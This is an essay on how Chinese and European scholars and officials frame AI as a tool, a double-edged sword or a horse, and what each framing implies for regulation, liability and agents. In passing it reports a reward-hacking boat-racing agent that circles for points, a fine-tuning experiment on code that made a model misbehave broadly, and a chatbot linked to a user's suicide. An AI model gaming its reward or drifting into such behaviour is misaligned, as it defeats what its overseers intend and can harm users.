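
Some Chinese scholars think it is a mistake to see AI as a tool. In *Reconstruction of the AI Governance Paradigm*, Sun and Wang (2026) accept that the neutrality thesis works well for traditional tools, but think it fails for systems that learn, change and develop abilities nobody planned. The design, training data and algorithms already carry the culture and prejudices of the people who made them, so values are present before anyone uses the system. They also cite a 2025 experiment in which researchers gave an apparently well-behaved model a little further training on computer code, and its behaviour then went wrong in many other areas. Neither the training task nor the later questions explain this the way a murderer's intention explains a stabbing.

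Sun Kaiqi and Wang Jue worry mainly about what they call "reverse value alignment". AI developers use "alignment" to mean trying to make a system act in accordance with human values. Sun and Wang think people can also adjust to the system. People first accept an AI system that only appears to share their values, then let it guide their judgements, and finally give priority to whatever it can calculate. Sun and Wang already see a small sign of this in users who phrase their questions the way a machine handles best. They quote Jacques Ellul, and their argument is close to his view that living with a technology changes the people who think they control it.

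Their solution is to treat humans and AI as two subjects who have to find a balance. They admit that AI is only a "quasi-subject" at present, and that the two would be equal only at the level of ideas. Their practical proposals fit poorly with this equality. They would make AI systems answerable within the chain of social responsibility, and would limit their lifespan, abilities, computing power and influence. They even suggest a decay function that would gradually weaken a system until it stopped working.

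The criticism does not need this solution. A program that rejects job applicants because of prejudice in its training data is not neutral, even if we don't regard it as a subject. Making AI itself answerable could also help the company that sold it avoid blame. Armin Grunwald similarly fears that talk of AI's dominance hides the companies behind it.

Shang Huping and Liu Hongmei (2025), in *西方“技术的价值中立”理想与国家治理使用中的“卫道”悖论*, reject the neutrality of technology without treating AI as a subject. They describe neutrality as a Western doctrine that helps Western countries sell their technology. They argue that ChatGPT defends Western forms of government and is hostile to those of countries that are not friendly to the West, though they make an exception for individual, small-scale use. If they are right, the same argument should apply to Chinese models, which foreign governments could suspect of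 defending the Chinese system.

Yang, Chen and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai make a more radical claim in *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* ("Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of Superintelligence", 2026). They consider the popular view of AI as a tool short-sighted and harmful, and think it hides a risk to the way people exist, distinct from the familiar risks of misuse and error. Their main example is Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old American who became emotionally attached to Google's Gemini chatbot in 2025 and killed himself about two months later. His father has sued Google. The researchers think the danger grew out of the relationship itself, as repeated conversations changed what Gavalas believed and felt.

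The case is a serious problem for the use reading, because the user had no wish to harm anyone when he began. It is less clear that the case shows a new kind of existence. Engineers can change how a chatbot responds to a lonely or confused person, just as they can change the brakes on a car, so the side-effect reading may be enough to explain it.

Other Marxists defend the tool. Liu Fangxi (2025), in *自动社会机械大脑* ("The Automatic Social Mechanical Brain"), argues that machine intelligence is still human intelligence, because it belongs to the knowledge that society has built up in writing and other symbols, and that treating it as a non-human power is therefore an idealist mistake. The argument is a useful reminder that AI systems get their material from human knowledge, but it does not show that people can control the result. A stock market is entirely a human product and can still crash when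 nobody wants it to.

Officials side with the view that AI is a tool, but their wording implies that it might become something else. Two days before Xi spoke in Shanghai, the Party journal *Qiushi* published *让技术永远成为人的工具* (roughly, "Let technology always be a human tool"), a commentary under the pen name Wen Ping (Wen, 2026). Xi said that AI "should be a trusted tool for humanity". Both statements set a goal, which would be unnecessary if AI could only ever be a tool. In allowing that it might not remain one, the officials are closer to Sun and Wang than the word "tool" suggests.

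### The sword and the horse

The other official image of AI, a runaway horse, suits this worry better because a horse can bolt even when its rider means no harm, while a sword moves only when someone wields it. In the same speech in which he called AI a double-edged sword, Zhang said that people must prevent it from running away "like a wild horse". He also wanted humans to be able to press a "pause button" at critical moments, a control that a sword would not need.

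By July 2026 the horse metaphor had become much less threatening. Xi told the Shanghai conference that China was improving its laws and ethical principles so that "this fine steed of AI gallops with both speed and stability". Xinhua's report on the conference used the same image. It called the horse a 千里马, a legendary animal that can run a thousand *li* (about 500 kilometres) in a day, and used the verb 驾驭, to drive or master. The horse may have been chosen partly because 2026 is a Year of the Horse.

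Xi's horse metaphor also fits his description of AI as a tool. Farmers and armies used horses as tools for thousands of years, and they needed reins because horses have a will of their own. The metaphor does not prove that AI has a will, but it allows for behaviour that users did not choose, which Sun and Wang find missing from the tool view.

The two horse metaphors support different policies. If the wild horse has bolted, the first task is to stop it, whatever the effect on its speed. The fine steed is already under control and only has to run fast without stumbling. A good horse can be both fast and steady, so the second metaphor makes development and security look easy to coordinate. This is often harder in practice, because a company that spends another three months testing a model for dangerous faults will release it three months later, and a competitor may not wait.

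Both images also leave out the harm AI can do when it works properly and obeys, such as the lost jobs that worried Zhang. The car and its exhaust are a better comparison for that kind of harm.

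## What the framing implies for governing AI, and what it does not

People who call AI a double-edged sword usually argue, roughly, that AI brings both benefit and harm, that both matter, and that governments should therefore promote the benefit and prevent the harm. In a typical version, Yao (2025) warns in *Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China* that the risks could get out of control if innovation runs ahead of governance, but that bad governance could stifle innovation. Yao proposes pursuing development and security with "two hands, both strong".

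The double-edged sword framing is a reason to look for both benefits and harms, and it rules out policies that ignore either. A ministry that exempted all medical AI from testing because some of it saves lives would make this mistake, and so would a hospital that refused all diagnostic software because some of it makes errors.

The framing doesn't offer much more guidance than that, because hardly anyone wants less benefit or more harm. Policy gets difficult when the same measure affects both, such as a safety test that delays a useful product. To decide whether the delay is worth it, a government needs to know several things that the framing leaves out.

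### Three double-edged systems

Suppose engineers propose two AI systems, A and B, whose effects can all be measured in the same arbitrary units. Both bring a benefit of 100. A is certain to do harm of 20, while B has a 1 per cent chance of causing a loss of 50,000. The engineers could add a safeguard to B that reduces its benefit by 10 and cuts the chance of that loss to 0.1 per cent. The expected harm is each loss multiplied by its probability.

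| System | Benefit | Expected harm | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 20 | +80 |
| B | 100 | 1% of 50,000 = 500 | −400 |
| B with the safeguard | 90 | 0.1% of 50,000 = 50 | +40 |

All three are double-edged. On these figures, though, a government should allow A, refuse B, and allow B with the safeguard.

B would usually look like the best of them, because in 99 cases out of 100 nothing goes wrong and people get 100 from B but only 80 from A. A clean record is therefore weak evidence that a system like B is safe.

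The verdict on B with the safeguard is also sensitive to the estimated risk. If the real chance of disaster is 0.2 per cent, the expected harm is 100 and the total falls to −10. Nobody can measure the chance of an AI catastrophe that precisely, and experts do not agree on which danger is the greatest. Dong (2025), in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, mentions mass unemployment, algorithmic discrimination, a takeover by superintelligence, and things that nobody has thought of yet. Dong also argues that countries and companies define the risk in ways that suit them. American talk of "existential risks" from the most advanced models, for instance, presents American companies as both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it. Even if Dong is right, the warnings could still be correct.

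Whether people can separate the harm from the benefit depends partly on how much benefit they lose by doing so. The safeguard removes most of the danger from B and reduces its benefit by only 10. If it reduced the benefit by more than 50, B would not be worth building even with the safeguard.

Expected values also don't reflect whether people can recover from a loss. An insurer can rely on averages because the premiums on thousands of houses pay for the one that burns. A society that suffers B's disaster may not get another 99 attempts to make up for it. One could give irreversible losses more weight, but the calculation doesn't determine how much more.

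The totals also don't show who gains and who loses. A's harm of 20 could be a slight nuisance to all its users, or it could fall entirely on people who get none of the benefit, like the neighbours of Grunwald's landfill. In *从科学文化看人工智能发展的“可能”与“应当”* ("The 'Possibility' and 'Oughtness' of AI Development"), the philosophers Wang Qian and Zhang Wei (2026) object to AI that benefits a few people at others' expense, and add that those few may not realise they are harming anyone.

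### Acting in time

A government that knows all this may still act too late. In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described this problem, now called the control dilemma. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody can foresee which changes it needs. By the time its harms are obvious, so many people and businesses depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

Yao thinks now is the best time to act because AI "remains malleable". On Collingridge's account, this is also when governments know least about what to do. Wang and Zhang note that most ethical codes and rules for AI respond to harms that have already appeared, and that gradual harms often become clear only when it is too late to reverse them. They want experts to assess possible directions for AI in advance and decide which should continue. This is sensible, but it requires foresight that Collingridge thought was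 missing.

Sometimes people can foresee a misuse of AI years before lawmakers ban it. "Nudification" apps turn ordinary photographs of people into realistic fake nudes. *人工智能风险研究* ("Research on the Risks of AI") (Wang Yanyu, 2020) describes how, in April 2018, someone put the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub's face onto a pornographic actor's body, and the images spread quickly online. Six years later, EU lawmakers adopted the *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) without a ban on such apps. The amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 did not include one either. Member states and the European Parliament added a ban in March 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. By then there had been a global outcry over fake nudes made by Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, as Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI 'nudifier' apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026)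 reports.

The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) announced. A day later, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge a ban, but this suggests that removing an established product is harder than keeping it off the market. But only half of the control dilemma applies here. Lawmakers seem to have lacked urgency more than knowledge, since anyone could have foreseen the harm in 2024, because it had already happened to Ayyub.

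### Matching the remedy to the reading

The three readings of ambivalence imply different remedies. If users cause harm deliberately, governments need rules for users, such as criminal penalties or licences. If well-meaning users cause harm, punishing bad intentions achieves nothing, so governments need to monitor systems in use and make someone liable for the damage. If the benefit and the harm come from the same features, the main decision is what to build.

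Wang and Zhang give an example that fits the inseparability reading well, although they use it to make a broader point. In an old Chinese story, a cook named Ding carves an ox with such skill that the work itself is good for him. Wang and Zhang imagine a "smart knife" that could do the job faster and more cleanly. They object partly that it would be expensive and use a lot of energy, which engineers might be able to fix. But no engineer could build a knife that does all of Ding's work and still leaves him the work that is good for him. Rules against misuse would not help him, and he would have little basis for suing the maker over a defect.

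A government still has options other than banning the technology. Weng Chunlu's *从二阶防控到四阶规避* ("From Second-Order Prevention to Fourth-Order Avoidance", 2025) proposes that companies pay to retrain the workers their robots replace. This would not give Ding his old work back, but it would use some of what companies gain from automation to help the workers it harms.

The AI Act preserves consumers' existing rights to compensation for defective products. Weng, a doctoral student at China's Central Party School, asks whether the data supplier, the software engineer or the hospital should pay when a diagnostic system recommends the wrong treatment because of biased data. A court might settle that, but Weng adds that holding someone responsible afterwards cannot undo a catastrophe. Liability therefore suits A much better than B. A's owner can pay for harm of 20, but no company could pay for harm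 of 50,000, so the threat of a lawsuit would not make B's owner careful enough.

Weng suggests that makers of robots that can act physically should pay a deposit proportional to the worst damage the robot could do. For something like B, the deposit would be so large that nobody would build it, so a rule about money would in effect determine what gets built.

In practice, lawmakers mix the remedies. The nudification ban in the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) treats "deployers", who use an AI system, differently from "providers", who put it on the market. Deployers break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making the forbidden images. This follows the use reading, but the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home therefore falls under other laws,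 including criminal law.

Providers break the ban if their system exists to make such images, or if the images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks adequate safeguards. The lawmakers mention safeguards such as filters, training a model to refuse, and ways to detect abuse. Providers must also correct misuse that they observe or that others report, which requires some monitoring.

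The lawmakers explicitly left companies free to develop image generation. They evidently think engineers can remove the harm from a general image generator, but not from an app whose whole purpose is to undress people without their consent. That seems right, although it depends on how well the safeguards work, and someone who runs a downloaded model at home may be able to remove them.

### When nobody directs each step

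The use reading assumes that a person decides what the technology does. This is less true of AI agents, which choose many of their own steps. The AI Act's explanation of what counts as an AI system already includes the ability to operate without human intervention.

Wang Yanyu describes an early example in which OpenAI researchers trained an agent to play a boat-racing game. The agent learned that it could collect more rewards by circling than by racing properly, and it kept circling even though its boat caught fire and hit others. Nobody had misused the agent or told it to ignore the race. The researchers had rewarded it for points, which turned out to be a poor substitute for what they wanted.

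The use reading still covers a criminal who tells an agent to steal passwords. It fits less well when a hotel owner asks an agent for an advertising campaign and the agent generates a realistic nude image of an actual guest. The owner did not intend this, and the EU ban does not cover deployers who generate such images by accident. The provider breaks the ban only if the result was foreseeable and reproducible and the safeguards were inadequate. If the image was a one-off that nobody could have foreseen, nobody has broken the ban, and the guest has to rely on other laws, such as data protection law.

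Lawmakers could make whoever starts an agent liable for everything it does, much as some countries treat the owners of dangerous animals. People harmed by an agent would then have someone to sue, and users would be more careful about what they delegate. But liability would not give users control over each step. Weng points out that automating the whole process from perception to action removes points at which a person could intervene. A self-driving car may identify a pedestrian, calculate a path and brake within a tenth of a second, before a passenger could check the decision.

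With agents, most of the useful decisions therefore come before or after the harmful step. Someone has to decide which accounts an agent can use, which actions need a person's approval, and how to stop it. Weng wants critical systems to have a physical cut-off that does not depend on the software, like a circuit breaker. These decisions concern design and monitoring, so governments that assume harm depends on how people use AI will have less and less to regulate as agents do more by themselves. They will also face the problem of prediction that Liebert and Schmidt raised about late-modern technology.

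### The same premise in different laws

EU lawmakers and Chinese regulators both start from the premise that AI brings benefits and harms. The EU's AI Act opens with recitals, which explain the reasons for the law. Recital 4 lists benefits in fields including healthcare, farming and climate policy. Recital 5 adds that AI may cause physical, psychological, societal or economic harm, depending on how people use it and how far it has developed.

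This premise did not determine what rules followed. In 2026 lawmakers banned nudification and postponed the duties for "high-risk" AI systems in the same amending law. For systems in areas such as employment, education and policing, the duties now begin in December 2027, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. For AI safety components in products that EU safety laws already cover, they begin in August 2028. Recitals 4 and 5 are compatible with both the ban and the delay.

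China's rules changed even faster. Article 3 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023) commits the state to giving equal weight to development and security, and to combining innovation with governance by law. Regulators published a stricter draft in April and the final version in July, although nobody had found in the meantime that AI was any less double-edged. The final version exempted research and internal uses that offer no service to the public in China, as the law firm Han Kun (2023) explains in *平衡与发展* ("Balance and Development"). The consultancy PwC (2023) adds that the regulators removed the draft's own fines and preferred to guide companies towards correcting their mistakes first.

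The premise also leaves open what counts as harm. Article 4 of the Chinese measures forbids generating content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, but the EU's lawmakers do not treat such content as a harm of AI. Both laws restrict sexual images, but the Chinese measures forbid obscene content as such, while the EU ban on non-consensual images depends on whether an identifiable person consented. A pornographic image of a fictional adult would therefore fall under the Chinese rule but outside that EU ban.

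Later Chinese law repeats the pattern. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, has a new article 20, a single sentence under which the state supports AI research, training data and computing power, and also improves ethical rules and strengthens risk monitoring and safety supervision. The law professor Zhao Peng, quoted on the Chinese news site Huanqiu (2026), sees this as the policy of coordinating development and security. Like that policy, the article does not settle conflicts between the two. Caixin's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025) describes a shift towards rules for particular sectors, which may have to settle them.

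### Can benefits offset a catastrophe?

Some scholars think that talk of balance is itself dangerous, because it implies that enough benefit could make up for a catastrophe. The Chinese scholar Liu Yidong even uses the sword metaphor to make this point. According to Wang Yanyu, Liu's "double-edged sword dilemma" is that people can neither offset nor remedy the greatest errors. In 1999 Liu also introduced the term 致毁知识, roughly "knowledge that enables destruction", and later warned that AI could produce it. Nobody can withdraw such knowledge, such as the instructions for a weapon, once it has spread.

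Weng makes a similar objection. He fears an AI equivalent of the Chernobyl accident and thinks governments should treat the worst cases as certain, not as small probabilities. He also wants "bottom lines" that AI development must never cross, and cites Jonas's absolute prohibition on endangering the conditions in which later generations will live.

The objection does not matter for B in the original example, because B fails even when benefits can offset harm. It matters if B's benefit rises from 100 to 1,000, which makes the expected value +500 but leaves the chance of disaster at 1 per cent. Anyone who only balances benefit against harm would then build B, but Weng would not. His answer seems better if the disaster is something like the collapse of a society.

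But his rule goes wrong if governments take it literally. Once they treat the disaster as certain, it no longer matters whether its probability is 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent, so the safeguard looks like a waste of 10. Weng does not apply the rule this strictly himself. He wants regulators to keep adjusting safety thresholds to balance safety and efficiency.

A more workable version would set a maximum acceptable chance of catastrophe. Governments would refuse anything above that limit, whatever its benefits, and weigh benefits against harms only below it. Estimating the chance and choosing the limit would still be difficult and controversial.

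### Is the phrase empty?

The opposite complaint is that calling AI double-edged is harmless but empty. Saying that every technology brings benefit and harm is close to trivial, as the smoke detector example showed, and the phrase is compatible with a ban as well as a delay. A politician who uses it risks very little, since almost nothing could prove it wrong.

The best defense of the framing is that it draws attention to both the benefits and the risks of AI. Wang and Zhang think that engineers, managers and government officials may care more about what AI can deliver, while scholars in the humanities and ordinary citizens may care more about whether it is right. The first group can overlook ethical problems, and the second can miss the central problem because they do not understand the technology. A phrase that makes both groups listen is useful even if it does not settle their disagreements.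 In an official question-and-answer text on the 2023 measures, the Chinese government mentioned the new opportunities from generative AI in the same sentence as false information, privacy violations and bias. A company reading this could hardly conclude that the government cared only about the opportunities or only about the risks.

This reply works best when someone is ignoring one side, and less well at international conferences, where nearly everyone already acknowledges both. Dong describes experts who agree on shared risks, sign declarations, and then watch their countries return to fierce competition. A speaker who wants the phrase to mean more could name a benefit they would give up to avoid a particular harm, or a harm they would accept for a benefit. China's regulators made the second kind of choice in July 2023, when they dropped the fines.
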